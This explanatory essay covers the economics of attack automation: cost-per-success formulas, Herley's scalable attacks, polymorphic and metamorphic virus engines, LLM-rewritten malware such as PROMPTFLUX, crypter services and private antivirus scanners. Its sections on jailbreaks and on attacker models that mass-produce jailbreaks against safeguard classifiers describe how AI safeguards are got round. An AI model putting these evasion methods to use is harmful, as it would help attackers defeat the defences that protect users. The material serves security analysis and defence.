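# How automation turns bespoke attacks into cheap mass-produced ones, from malware and spam to jailbreaks

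## What makes an attack bespoke, reusable or mass-produced

Attackers decide which attacks are worth making by weighing what they spend against what they get back. Much of the spending is on skilled labour, because someone has to find a weakness, write the code or wording that exploits it, and get it past the target's defences. Attacks stay expensive and are reserved for valuable targets when an attacker must repeat that labour for every use, but become cheap and common when software can repeat it. Malware writers and spammers automated this work long ago. Language models that write attacks on other language models may be bringing the same change to a newer kind of target, though how similar the cases are depends on costs that are easy to overlook.

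### The attacks and the defences

*Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, defines malware as a program that someone covertly inserts into another program to destroy data, run intrusive software or otherwise compromise the victim's system. Antivirus software detects malware mainly by signatures, patterns taken from malware that analysts have already seen. A signature may be an exact fingerprint of one file or a looser rule that matches a whole family of files. This method works very well on known malware but, as Souppaya and Scarfone acknowledge, much less well on malware that an attacker has customised. Protection against new malware is also delayed, because a vendor has to obtain a sample, write the signature and send it out, and one vendor may do this several hours before another.

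A spam filter does a similar job for email. It scores each message on features such as its wording, its links and the reputation of the machine that sent it, and diverts messages that resemble earlier spam.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system, its procedures or its controls that someone could exploit. Most of the definitions in NIST's online glossary entry for *vulnerability* amount to this. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* lecture notes define an exploit as the tool, usually software, that uses a vulnerability to attack a system, and a patch as something that removes or reduces the vulnerability. Once a machine has the patch, the exploit no longer works on it.

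Jailbreaks are the equivalent for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which developers train to refuse certain requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe jailbreaks as prompting strategies that aim to get round a model's safeguards and extract harmful information. A universal jailbreak works for most requests in a given field of misuse. Developers often add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs and blocks what it rates as harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues built one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. They trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written set of harmful and permissible categories, so a developer can revise the categories and retrain when a new threat appears. The newer system that Cunningham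 and colleagues tested checks each answer together with its question, because some disguised answers look harmless on their own.

All these defences change in response to attacks. The cost of an attack depends largely on how soon they change and how much of the attacker's work each change makes useless.

### What one successful use costs

Let F be the price of the skilled work that goes into one attack, and let u be the other costs of one successful use: sending it, hosting it, finding someone worth attacking, and turning the result into money. An attack is bespoke if the attacker must repeat the skilled work for each use or target, so every success costs F + u.

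An attacker works out a reusable attack once and copies it until the defender blocks it. If it succeeds L times before then, the skilled work is spread over L successes, and the cost per success is F/L + u. Malware sent unchanged to thousands of people is reusable until antivirus vendors distribute a signature for it. A bespoke attack is the extreme case in which L equals one.

Mass-produced attacks come from a generator, a program that makes new attacks. The attacker pays G to build the generator, which yields N successful uses over its lifetime. Each candidate attack costs g to make and works with probability p. If candidates succeed or fail independently, the attacker needs 1/p of them on average per success, which cost g/p. The total cost per success is G/N + g/p + u.

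Economists would call F (for a reusable attack) and G fixed costs, since the attacker pays them once however often the attack runs. The marginal cost, the cost of one more success, is u for a reusable attack that still works and g/p + u for a generator that still works. For a bespoke attack, the marginal cost includes the skilled work, which is its disadvantage for the attacker.

The figures in the table are invented and show only how the formulas behave.

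| Kind of attack | Cost per successful use | Invented figures | Result, leaving out u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke | F + u | F = $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Reusable, slow defender | F/L + u | F = $10,000, L = 5,000 | $2 |
| Reusable, fast defender | F/L + u | F = $10,000, L = 100 | $100 |
| Mass-produced | G/N + g/p + u | G = $50,000, N = 100,000, g = $0.10, p = 0.05 | $2.50 |

A defender who cuts the life of the reusable attack from 5,000 uses to 100 makes it fifty times as expensive per use. With the generator, blocking each attack the moment it succeeds adds nothing to the attacker's costs, because the $2.50 figure already assumes that every successful candidate works only once. That figure consists of $0.50 for the generator and $2 for the twenty candidates needed, on average, to get one success. If each successful candidate lasted for ten uses, the $2 would fall to $0.20. A polymorphic engine,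 which changes the appearance of each copy of a malicious program but not its function, is a generator of this kind.

In the slow-defender row, the reusable attack is cheaper than the generator, costing $2 rather than $2.50, and the two break even when L is 4,000. Building a generator saves money when defenders are quick, so attackers would probably build one only after the defence has shortened the life of their ordinary attacks.

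A defender facing a generator can still lower N or p. Suppose analysts find a feature shared by all of the generator's output and block it after 1,000 successes. G/N then rises from $0.50 to $50, and each success costs $52. Or suppose a better classifier lowers p from 0.05 to 0.001. The candidates needed for one success then cost $100, about what a success cost with the reusable attack against the fast defender. In both cases the defender has to recognise a method instead of a single example. That is usually harder, but how much harder depends on the kind of attack and has to be measured.

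The formulas also count only g as the cost of a failed candidate. They leave out exposure cost, which is the attacker's loss of accounts, infrastructure and secrecy when a failed candidate reaches the defender.

A generator does not affect u unless someone builds it for that purpose. If u is $50, again an invented figure, a reusable attack at $2 a use costs $52 in total, and a tool that removed the $2 would save the attacker less than 4 percent. Bank password theft is a real case of a large u. The thieves need money mules, people who accept a reversible transfer from the victim's account and send the money on in a form that the bank cannot reverse. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, reports that a mule is good for one or two transfers before transactions begin to bounce, so the business is limited by recruiting mules rather than by stealing passwords.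 Better malware would give these thieves more passwords that they cannot use.

### Herley's scalable and non-scalable attacks

Herley had set out the underlying argument four years earlier in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). He sought to explain why only a small fraction of the internet's nearly two billion users seemed to come to harm in any year, although many neglected basic precautions. His explanation distinguishes scalable attacks, where doubling the number of people attacked less than doubles the cost, from non-scalable ones, where the cost exactly doubles. Spam is scalable because ten million messages cost hardly more than five million once the infrastructure exists. A con artist who studies each victim is running a non-scalable attack. Rewards grow in proportion to the number attacked in both cases, so the scalable attacker's profit more than doubles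 with each doubling. Under those conditions "you attack everyone as often as possible", Herley told the workshop where he presented the work, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

An attacker's reward is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people reached, Y is the yield (the share who fall for the attack) and V is the average value taken from each victim. For the same outlay, a scalable attacker reaches far more people than a targeted one, so the targeted attacker needs a higher Y or V to match the reward. If the scalable attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people and the targeted victims are worth 1,000 times as much, the targeted attacker needs more than ten times the yield to earn more.

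The gap looks worse with real numbers. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If it only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends one hour per victim, priced at the minimum wage, reaches 386 people, while the spam campaign reached about 900,000 times as many. Researching each victim does help. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16 percent of people fell for a generic phishing email (a message that tricks the reader into giving up a password or similar secret) and 72 percent fell for a targeted one, or 4.5 times as many. But even if the spam campaign reached only 100,000 times as many people, the targeted attacker would still need victims worth about 22,000 times the average.

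Competition also hurts the attacker who spends an hour on each victim. Mass attackers flood the market with stolen passwords and hijacked machines, so prices fall while her work takes as long as before. She is left with rich targets, a strategy that works only if wealth is both concentrated and visible from outside. Finding those targets is also expensive. According to the 2014 article, a set of clues that identifies a profitable target with 90 percent confidence when one person in 100 is profitable does so with only 0.09 percent confidence when one in 100,000 is. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives an everyday example. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

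*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out that scale also makes an attack more visible, since one that reaches millions alerts both defenders and rivals. L, as used above, therefore depends partly on the attacker, because the more he uses a reusable attack, the sooner somebody writes a signature for it.

Herley's distinction does not line up exactly with the three kinds of attack. His scalable class includes both reusable and mass-produced attacks, and he calls all of them "mass-produced attacks". More importantly, his test considers how costs grow, not how high they are. The 2014 article counts any attack that involves effort per target as non-scalable, so a generator that costs a hundredth of a cent per victim falls into the same class as a con artist who spends a week on each. This hardly mattered when he wrote, because effort per target meant human effort, but it matters now. Hetzel,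 Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026) remark in *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, a paper on electronic voting, that Herley's view of personalisation as unprofitable might no longer hold given artificial intelligence.

They do not test the remark, but Herley's own example shows why it needs testing. The spam campaign earned $0.000008 per message. If personal wording multiplied the yield by 4.5, it would be worth buying only below two or three thousandths of a cent per message. If a language model wrote each letter for a tenth of a cent (an invented price), the letters would cost $350,000 and raise revenue from $2,800 to $12,600. Mail would have to earn roughly 36 times as much per message to justify that price. Some fraud surely does, so cheap tailoring undermines Herley's conclusion first for the better-paying frauds, and last or never for bulk advertising spam.

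### Two meanings of "bespoke"

People call an attack bespoke for one of two reasons. The attacker may have made it for one defence, such as a particular antivirus product, browser version or set of safeguards on a model. Or the attacker may have made it for one victim or request, as with an email that mentions the recipient's colleagues, or a jailbreak that gets one question answered and fails on the next.

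Producing a variant of an attack is easily confused with tailoring an attack to one person. Souppaya and Scarfone discuss both under the heading of customisation. They describe unskilled attackers who use toolkits to produce their own variants of malware, and attackers who study a person's social networks in order to deceive that person. A toolkit user buys the toolkit, chooses some settings and can send the variant to anyone, whereas research into one person's social networks is useless against anybody else.

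An attacker who breaks a defence gains in proportion to the number of people who rely on it. Hetzel and colleagues quantify this for two ways of checking that an encryption key belongs to the person it names. In one, everybody trusts a central authority, and an attacker who obtains the authority's secret key can deceive everybody. In the other, users vouch for one another. The best-connected key in a 2009 network of 39,796 keys had signatures from 965 others, so stealing one key directly affects at most about 2.4 percent of the network. Safeguards on a hosted language model resemble the central authority, because one set protects every conversation and whoever gets past it can do so from any account. But the developer can also repair the safeguards for everyone at once, whereas a software company has to wait for millions of customers to install a patch.

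*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calculates the value of an attack as the profit per exploit times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. Work against a defence is part of that cost. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, which is why attackers have mostly left obscure software alone. Work on a victim reduces the profit per exploit, because the attacker has to repeat it for each victim. Attackers have therefore had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each one, and the paper argues that language models could let them do both.

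Its most concrete evidence concerns depth. The team had language models search half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, for passwords and other secrets. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70 percent of what it flagged was correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95 percent correct. The scan cost $1.50 with the conventional tool and roughly $60 to $100 with the cheaper language models, which could therefore read one employee's email closely for 40 to 67 cents. However, the experiment assumes the attacker has already broken in, so it is evidence about the cost of tailoring an attack to a victim, not the cost of getting past the defences.

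The same distinction applies to jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is specific to one defence but works across many requests. Its author does the skilled work once and can then ask nearly anything in the field until the developer closes the gap. A single-request jailbreak has to be remade for the next request, even if the safeguards have not changed. An attacker model, a language model that writes and improves jailbreaks against another, may produce single-request jailbreaks very cheaply and still fall behind when the developer updates the safeguards. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of requests or attempts on which an attack works. When measured against one fixed version of a model, this rate helps to estimate p but provides almost no information about N.

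## Polymorphic engines that change how malware looks

By the early 1990s virus writers were building programs that generated new attacks, because scanners could easily catch identical copies by their signatures. A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs, and the first viruses copied the same bytes every time. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes the signature of such a virus as a sequence of instructions, unique to the virus and present in every copy, that a scanner could search for. The trade newsletter Virus Bulletin (1992) printed these sequences, which were usually 24 bytes long.

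### Encrypting the body

If a virus encrypts its body with a new key for each infection, the encrypted body has no fixed bytes for a scanner to search for. Nachenberg, an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, illustrates this with letters in place of machine code. With a key of 1, each letter moves one place along the alphabet and VIRUS becomes WJSVT. With a key of 2, it becomes XKTWU. A scanner searching for VIRUS finds neither copy, and a scanner searching for WJSVT misses the second.

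A processor cannot run encrypted instructions, though, so each copy also has to carry a short readable routine that decrypts the rest. In the first encrypted viruses this routine was the same in every copy, so analysts began to search for it instead. With Cascade, which a German programmer wrote in 1987, they could search for only the first couple of dozen bytes, according to *1986-1987 The Prologue*, a chapter in a history of viruses by the antivirus firm Dr Solomon's. That was usually enough to detect the virus, but a short signature is more likely to appear in a harmless program by chance, so scanners also tried a few simple decryption methods on the suspect code to check for a known virus.

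### From 1260 to the Mutation Engine

Mark Washburn then varied the decryption routine as well. He built 1260, the first polymorphic virus, from Vienna, an older virus whose code had appeared in a book. Fridrik Skulason, who analyzed 1260 for Virus Bulletin (1990), found that it inserted do-nothing instructions at random throughout the decryption routine and sometimes changed the order of the useful ones. The longest sequence common to every copy was three bytes, too short to search for.

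Skulason still found two features in every copy. Each infected program began with a jump to a point 1,260 bytes before the end of the file, and the useful instructions all appeared, in some order, within the first 39 bytes of the virus. Checking for these features takes a small program instead of a search string. Many vendors could not write one, according to *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, another chapter of the Dr Solomon's history, because they had been relying on search strings that other people extracted. Two years later, many products still missed Washburn's viruses. Vendors that wrote such programs got more false alarms, because a test loose enough to match every decryption routine will also match some innocent code.

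The virus did little harm. *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism* recounts that it was not infectious enough to spread, and that the first polymorphic virus to affect many users was Tequila, a Swiss virus that got loose in April 1991. Washburn published his source code, but other virus writers took only the idea and wrote their own versions, so each new polymorphic virus still needed a capable programmer.

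A Bulgarian who called himself Dark Avenger changed this with his Mutation Engine, or MtE, which antivirus researchers first saw in early 1992. Tarkan Yetiser's 1992 report, which survives in *MtE (Mutation Engine) Review*, describes a module of about 2 kilobytes, not itself a virus, that an author could link into a virus and call whenever the virus needed a newly encrypted copy and a routine to decrypt it. The package included documentation and a sample virus. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian `Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* reports that Dark Avenger posted it on several bulletin boards and listed a telephone number for technical support, but that callers got no response. He had done the one-time work of building the generator, G in the earlier formulas, and other authors could make their viruses polymorphic by linking a file.

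Far fewer MtE viruses appeared than researchers had expected. *1992 Michelangelo*, also from Dr Solomon's, counts "about a dozen or two", and a later tally in the *MtE Review* reaches 33. Virus authors had noticed that a scanner able to detect one MtE virus could detect the others fairly easily. In May 1992, The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* reported that Joe Wells of the antivirus firm Certus had detected them by searching for signs of the engine rather than the virus.

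Yetiser found that the engine's output was regular. About 91 percent of copies used one type of decryption routine and 3.5 percent used two others, while the engine failed to encrypt the virus at all in the remaining 5.5 percent. His detector used three algorithms and one search string, and it recognised all of the approximately 1,000 copies of each of two viruses. He had studied both viruses before he wrote the detector, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Two established scanners also did well on the same copies, though one missed every copy in its quick mode.

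Even a small miss rate was a serious problem for virus scanners. In early tests by Vesselin Bontchev of the University of Hamburg, cited in *A Discussion of Polymorphism*, three scanners missed 0.04, 0.14 and 7.86 percent of the copies of one MtE virus. Ször and Ferrie recall miss rates as high as 10 percent in *Hunting For Metamorphic*. They explain that if a user replaces only the infected files the scanner finds, the virus keeps spreading from the ones the scanner missed, until every program on the machine may be infected and the scanner detects none of them.

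Even so, sharing the Mutation Engine had a drawback. A shared engine spreads G over many authors, but once vendors recognise it, all its users lose their protection together, and N, the number of successes it yields, stops growing. Sellers of crypters have the same problem with their customers. A virus writer can avoid it by building a private engine, but then he bears all of G himself.

### Letting the virus decrypt itself

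Writing a separate detector for every engine was slow. In a June 1992 editorial, Virus Bulletin estimated that maintaining a scanner took hundreds of hours a month, predicted that far fewer scanners would be on sale in three years, and asked what would happen when the number of viruses reached 10,000. By November 1996, there were more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, the main PC operating system of the time. Yet in January 1997, Nachenberg wrote that the battle against polymorphic viruses was under control, because several companies had adopted a technique called generic decryption.

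The technique works because a polymorphic virus has to decrypt its body before it can do anything else. The scanner loads a suspect program into an emulator, a simulated computer in which code can run without touching the real one. If the program is infected, the virus's decryption routine runs as usual and writes the original body into the simulated memory. The scanner periodically searches the parts of that memory that have changed for ordinary virus signatures. Some engines could, by Nachenberg's account, generate billions of billions of billions of different decryption routines, but the body was the same each time, so the same signature could match every copy.

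Nachenberg estimates that a complex engine took weeks or months to write, and that generic decryption cut the time a researcher needed to add detection for it from days or months to minutes or hours. Ször and Ferrie, who also worked at Symantec, give similar figures. Neither estimate includes the work of building the emulator. A vendor could build it once and reuse it for each new polymorphic virus, much as an attacker writes an engine once and uses it to make many copies.

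Emulation also takes time, most of it spent on clean files. Nachenberg says that emulating each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses but would be too slow for ordinary users. If the emulator stops after 15 instructions, a routine padded with do-nothing instructions can run past that limit. Win95/Bistro, a virus from 2000, could start with code that ran through millions of useless steps. Other viruses spread only on certain days, or only with a working internet connection, so the emulator may detect nothing suspicious however long it runs. Adrian Stepan of Microsoft thought emulation was too slow for very complex polymorphic code, and proposed translating suspect code into a form that the real processor could run safely at close to normal speed.

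### Code with no constant body

Metamorphic viruses rewrite their entire code, so an emulator has no constant body to uncover. Beaucamps, in *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses*, presents them as virus writers' response to emulation.

The early examples were easy to detect. Win95/Regswap, from December 1998, changed which registers (small storage locations in the processor) its code used but kept the same instructions, so a search pattern with a few wildcards could find it. Win32/Ghost shuffled its ten subroutines, which can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. Ször and Ferrie point out that search strings could still detect it, presumably because shuffling did not change the subroutines themselves. The number of variants an engine can make is therefore a poor guide to how hard they are to detect.

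Win95/Zperm was harder to detect because it added and removed jumps and junk instructions and sometimes replaced an instruction with an equivalent one. No search string could find it, either in the file or in memory. Its author, Zombie, made the engine available to other virus writers. His later virus, Zmist, took a host program apart, inserted its own code among the pieces and rebuilt the program. In testing, the rebuilt programs still ran.

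Defenders looked for whatever the rewriting could not change. The virus W95/Puron always executed the same core instructions in the same order, so a scanner that skipped the junk instructions and tracked the order could find it easily. An emulator could detect another virus, ACG, by watching for particular values that the virus passed to the operating system. But most antivirus products still missed ACG sometimes, and Ször and Ferrie expected that some viruses would defeat any emulator and that analysts would have to study those one at a time. Metamorphism can force defenders back to skilled work on each virus. It also makes more work for the attacker, who needs a better engine. Even ordinary polymorphic viruses, which took weeks or months to write, often had too many bugs to spread.

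All these engines travel inside the malware, so an analyst who has a sample also has the engine. Chaumette, Ly and Tabary used this to derive a signature for one class of polymorphic viruses from the mutation engine's code in a single sample. They claim that the signature misses no copies and raises very few false alarms. An attacker who distributes malware by download can keep the engine out of analysts' hands by running it on a server that builds a new file for each visitor. Analysts then have to collect files and work out what they have in common, and the attacker can change the engine at any time. However, defenders can block the server's address or have the server shut down, which they could not do to a virus that spread from disk to disk.

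Defenders can also ignore a program's appearance and look at what it does. Yetiser recommended integrity checkers, which record a fingerprint of each program and report any change, because most viruses have to modify other programs to spread. An integrity checker works without information about the particular virus, but it cannot detect an infection that was already there when it took the fingerprint. The Starship virus exploited this by infecting files only as the user copied them to a floppy disk. Some later scanners ran a suspect program inside a simulated operating system to see whether it would replicate. Ször and Ferrie call this very effective for DOS but much more difficult for Windows, which is harder to simulate.

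### Counting files and counting malware

The German testing company AV-TEST (2006) put ten common pieces of malware through about 40 runtime packers, tools that compress or wrap a program so that it unpacks itself when it runs. Using more than 500 versions and settings of these packers produced over 5,000 files, of which 2,941 still worked. Counting distinct files would give 2,941 pieces of malware, but a detector that could unpack them all would need to recognise only the original ten.

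Most products in 2006 could not do that reliably. Microsoft's detected 41 percent of the files and Sophos's 30 percent. Some vendors flagged the packer instead, which is like searching for the Mutation Engine rather than the virus. Panda detected 86 percent of the files this way but also raised 556 false alarms on harmless files, and two other products raised 1,854 and 2,091, according to AV-TEST's *Runtime Packers* (2006). Harmless programs also use packers, whereas they had no reason to contain the Mutation Engine. Defenders therefore need a feature that the variants share and that is rare in legitimate software.

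A count of new samples mostly reflects how often attackers run their generators. A count of malware families, groups of variants that descend from the same code, is a better though imperfect measure of how much new work analysts face. Neither count measures how hard a virus is to detect. The Mutation Engine would add 33 entries to a list of viruses and an unlimited number to a list of files, but one good detector could catch them all. The metamorphic virus ACG would also add very few entries to the list of viruses and a vast number to the list of files, but most antivirus products still sometimes missed it.

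### What theory rules out

Nachenberg compares the emulator's problem of when to stop to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can always work out whether another program will ever finish. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved something similar about viruses. For any virus detector, a virus writer could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then spreads if the detector calls it harmless and does nothing if the detector calls it a virus. The detector is wrong in both cases, so no detector can be right about every program. Cohen's proof does not rule out a scanner that is right about nearly all the programs people run, or one that accepts some false alarms to miss fewer viruses.

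Cohen's argument puts no limit on the length of a virus. In 2003, Diomidis Spinellis examined viruses of bounded length, which have only finitely many possible forms, so a detector could in principle check them all. He showed that detecting them reliably is still NP-complete, meaning that every known method can take impractically long on the worst cases. His proof describes a virus strain whose detector could also solve a famously hard logic problem. Detecting the Mutation Engine was far easier than that worst case and took only three algorithms and a search string.

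In a more practical study in 2007, Yingbo Song and colleagues examined polymorphic shellcode, the small piece of code that an exploit runs first on a victim's machine. They concluded that its decoding routines vary too much for either signatures or statistical models to describe, and recommended modelling normal data instead and treating departures from it as suspicious. This variation is a problem for a detector that tries to recognise the decoding routine, but much less of one for a detector that has time to run the routine and inspect the result. None of the three results predicts how regular a particular engine's output will be. Analysts had to measure that for MtE, and would have to do the same for jailbreaks that a language model writes.

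### Malware that asks a language model to rewrite it

A language model could replace the engine. In June 2025 Google's security researchers identified PROMPTFLUX, a dropper (a program that installs other malware) that requests code from Google's Gemini model to help it evade antivirus software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a variant that prompts Gemini to rewrite the malware's whole source code every hour.

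That report, from November 2025, gave no sign that PROMPTFLUX had worked outside testing. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists it as experimental. In the samples that the group describes in most detail, the author had disabled the function that replaces the old code with the new, and the malware in its current state could not compromise a victim's device or network. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reported the first known use of AI-powered malware in a real attack and named both PROMPTFLUX and a second program, PROMPTSTEAL, but only PROMPTSTEAL fits that description. The Russian state-backed group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program queries a language model for commands that collect documents and system information, not for ways to disguise itself.

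Malware that rewrites its own source code is older than language models. Ször and Ferrie describe Win32/Apparition, a virus that carried its source code, added or removed junk and recompiled itself whenever it found a compiler on the victim's machine. They also mention many script viruses that used the same technique, which is simpler in source code than in machine code. PROMPTFLUX is also a script, but with a model, its author can replace weeks of work on an engine with a paragraph of instructions. The rewritten code also need not follow patterns that an analyst could find by studying the engine, as Yetiser did with MtE.

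The lower G has to be weighed against a lower p, the chance that a candidate works. A mutation engine has to produce working code every time, because a virus that crashes its host reveals its presence. Yetiser found that MtE apparently always did, but a language model isn't guaranteed to. Google Threat Intelligence Group's account of PROMPTFLUX doesn't include how many rewritten copies still ran or how many got past antivirus software, so nobody can yet estimate p.

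The design also depends on a service that the attacker does not control. Each new version has to keep the original decoy program, the instructions for the next rewrite and the access key for Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX, and a copy that loses access to the model can no longer change. Attackers could avoid this by running their own model, but they would have to pay for it and keep it hidden. Defenders might look for the calls to the model, which every copy has to make however different its code looks. But many legitimate programs also call language models, so a scanner that flagged every such call would raise false alarms, as the products that flagged every packer did.

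## Crypter services and private antivirus testing

An attacker who cannot write a polymorphic engine can pay someone else to disguise his malware. He sends it to the seller of a crypter and gets back a file that does the same thing but that, according to the seller, no antivirus product detects. Intel 471's *A Briefing on Malware Crypting Services* (2024) reports that most serious criminals buy this service because disguising malware is complex and takes a lot of time.

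### What the customer buys

A crypter usually has two parts, a builder and a stub. The builder encrypts and scrambles the customer's program and attaches it to the stub, a small program that runs first on the victim's machine, decrypts the malware in memory and starts it. Like the decryption routine of an early encrypted virus, the stub has to stay readable, so antivirus vendors can write a signature for it. De la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo (2024) explain in *Understanding Crypter-as-a-Service in a popular underground marketplace* that once a signature exists, antivirus products quickly detect any malware that uses the stub, and the crypter becomes useless.

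Sellers therefore offer a continuing service. They call a wrapped file "fully undetectable" and often promise to wrap it again if antivirus products begin to detect it. In *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, Jeannot, Marion and colleagues (2026) examined 491 threads posted between January 2020 and August 2025 on a Russian-language crime forum that charged $200 to join. Guarantees there lasted three to seven days and included free re-wrapping. Some sellers replaced their stubs every 24 to 48 hours. One cheap automated service advertised that it "cleaned" its stubs every four hours, altering them until antivirus products no longer recognised them.

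Wrapping a file costs the seller almost nothing. Recorded Future's *Malware Crypting Services and the Threat Actors Who Sell Them*, a survey of 24 sellers up to May 2026, lists one who charges $30 to wrap a single Android app and $1,150 a month to wrap 40 a day. A customer who used the whole allowance would pay about 96 cents per file, too little to cover skilled work on each one. Cleaning a stub, which means finding what antivirus products recognise and changing it, probably does need skilled work, since some sellers ask for a day or two. But the seller does this once for everybody who uses the stub, so each customer pays only a share of F, the price of the skilled work.

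Hiring a crypter developer exclusively costs far more than using a shared service. On the Russian-language forum, a few criminals offered $5,000 to $15,000 a month for a full-time developer who would work only for them, complaining that the public services were too slow, too unstable or too widely shared. An automated service on the same forum sold unlimited wrapping for $109 a month, about 2% of the lowest salary. The quality surely differed, but a beginner with $109 could now get something that had once required a skilled programmer.

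The advertised price doesn't reflect the risk of fraud. Experienced members of the forum thought most crypter sellers were scammers or did poor work. Moderators made some sellers pay a deposit, and buyers could ask a guarantor to hold their money until delivery. Buyers had trouble even with established sellers. Recorded Future describes a customer who paid $6,119 for a month's use of a crypter and a remote-control program, said he had waited three weeks for access, and got half his money back.

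### Prices from 2011 to 2026

De la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo studied HackForums, an English-language forum on the open web. In April 2023 they collected 13 years of posts from its crypter section, a total of 1,492 threads and 128,384 comments. About a quarter of the threads came from people looking for a product or help. Of the 100 most viewed threads, which the researchers reviewed by hand, only 15 had been active since 2020. Activity in the section had never recovered from a steep fall in 2011, the year hackers leaked the details of nearly 200,000 forum members.

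The crypters in the 100 threads had much the same features, so sellers competed mainly on customer support and their stubs. In the 15 active threads, a standard stub, which many customers share, cost roughly $25 to $125 a month, and a lifetime licence cost $60 to $500. Private stubs, supposedly different for every customer, started at $20 to $25 for one file or $210 for a month. De la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo report that a private stub always costs more than a standard one, sometimes ten times as much.

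Trend Micro's *Crypter* gives an earlier series of prices from the Russian underground. A polymorphic crypter cost $100 in 2011, $80 in 2012 and $65 in 2013. The most basic kind fell from $10–$30 to $4–$10 in one year.

Prices have not kept falling at that rate. In an advisory of 8 September, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) gives US$25 as the lowest price for automated wrapping of one file, although Jeannot and colleagues found one service that charged $5. Most sellers in Recorded Future's survey who price by the file charge $30 to $500. For example, if a file wrapped for $30 infected 300 machines before antivirus products detected it, the wrapping would add ten cents to the cost of each infection.

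At the top of the market, sellers charge for exclusivity and speed. Recorded Future gives one seller's full price list:

| Plan | Price | Stubs | Promised cleaning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single file | $1,000 | not stated | not stated |
| Shared | $2,500 a month | one, for up to five customers | 24 to 48 hours |
| Private | $6,000 a month | one | 24 hours |
| Premium | $12,000 | two at a time | 4 to 12 hours |
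| Top premium | $20,000 | two at a time | 4 hours at most |

The two premium packages include other extras, so their prices do not measure speed alone. These figures also can't simply extend Trend Micro's series, because the product has changed. Sellers now also advertise that their crypters get malware past browser download warnings and, while it is running, past Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. Basic wrapping has stayed cheap, but one seller charges five times as much for getting past newer checks. Its ordinary crypter costs $500 a month, while one that comes with a code-signing certificate, which makes Windows treat a program as the work of a verified publisher, costs $2,500.

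### Testing in private

Before sending anyone a wrapped file, the attacker needs to know whether it will get past antivirus software. VirusTotal, a public service, runs files through dozens of antivirus products, but it shares the results with the security industry, so each test there would help vendors detect the file.

Private scanning services solve this problem by running a file through many legitimate antivirus products and reporting which ones detect it, without passing the file to the vendors. AVCheck, one of the largest, advertised itself as a "high-speed antivirus scantime checker", according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. Such a service is a test oracle, meaning anything that tells an attacker whether a candidate attack would be caught.

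Suppose only one wrapped file in twenty escapes detection. An attacker without an oracle would have to send out all twenty, and the nineteen failures would reach machines whose antivirus software reports suspicious files to its vendor. The vendor could use them to write a signature that also catches the twentieth. An attacker with an oracle makes twenty files and sends out only the one that passed. He still pays g/p to make the candidates, plus the scanning fees, but the vendors learn nothing from his failures. An unreliable generator is then nearly as useful as a good one, if candidates are cheap to make.

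Scan results also help to sell crypters, because customers have few other ways to judge what they are buying. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that sellers often deliver a scan report with the wrapped file. In 2023 one seller advertised results for a sample he had chosen himself, a common remote-control program. He claimed that wrapping it had reduced detections from 18 of 25 products to none on AVCheck, and from 11 of 21 to one on a second scanner.

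A clean report covers only the products the scanner runs, on the day it runs them. AVCheck's "scantime" check examined files on disk, but many antivirus products also monitor programs as they run. Some sellers now publish tests of running malware too. In April 2026, one claimed that his crypter got past most products in such a test and named one main exception.

### Arrests and seizures

Police have acted against this market several times. In November 2015, the UK's National Crime Agency, working with Trend Micro, shut down Refud.me and Cryptex Reborn, two popular crypting services. In 2018, US prosecutors won convictions against two men who ran Scan4You, an early private scanner, and a judge sentenced one of them, Ruslans Bondars, to 14 years in prison. In June 2024, Ukrainian police announced the arrest of a man who had allegedly crypted malware for ransomware gangs since 2021, at $100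 a file or $5,000 a month.

In the largest recent action, US authorities working with Dutch and Finnish police seized AVCheck and three linked sites, Cryptor.biz, Crypt.guru and Cryptor.live, on 27 May 2025. CyberScoop's *Top counter antivirus service disrupted in global takedown* (2025) reports that investigators had made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites sold. According to the security company BlackFog, Cryptor.biz charged from $40 for one day's access for one file and automatically re-wrapped the file if popular antivirus products detected it. The FBI linked the site to the people behind the Ryuk ransomware and to at least 37 other investigations in 29 of its field offices, according to court filings quoted in The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*.

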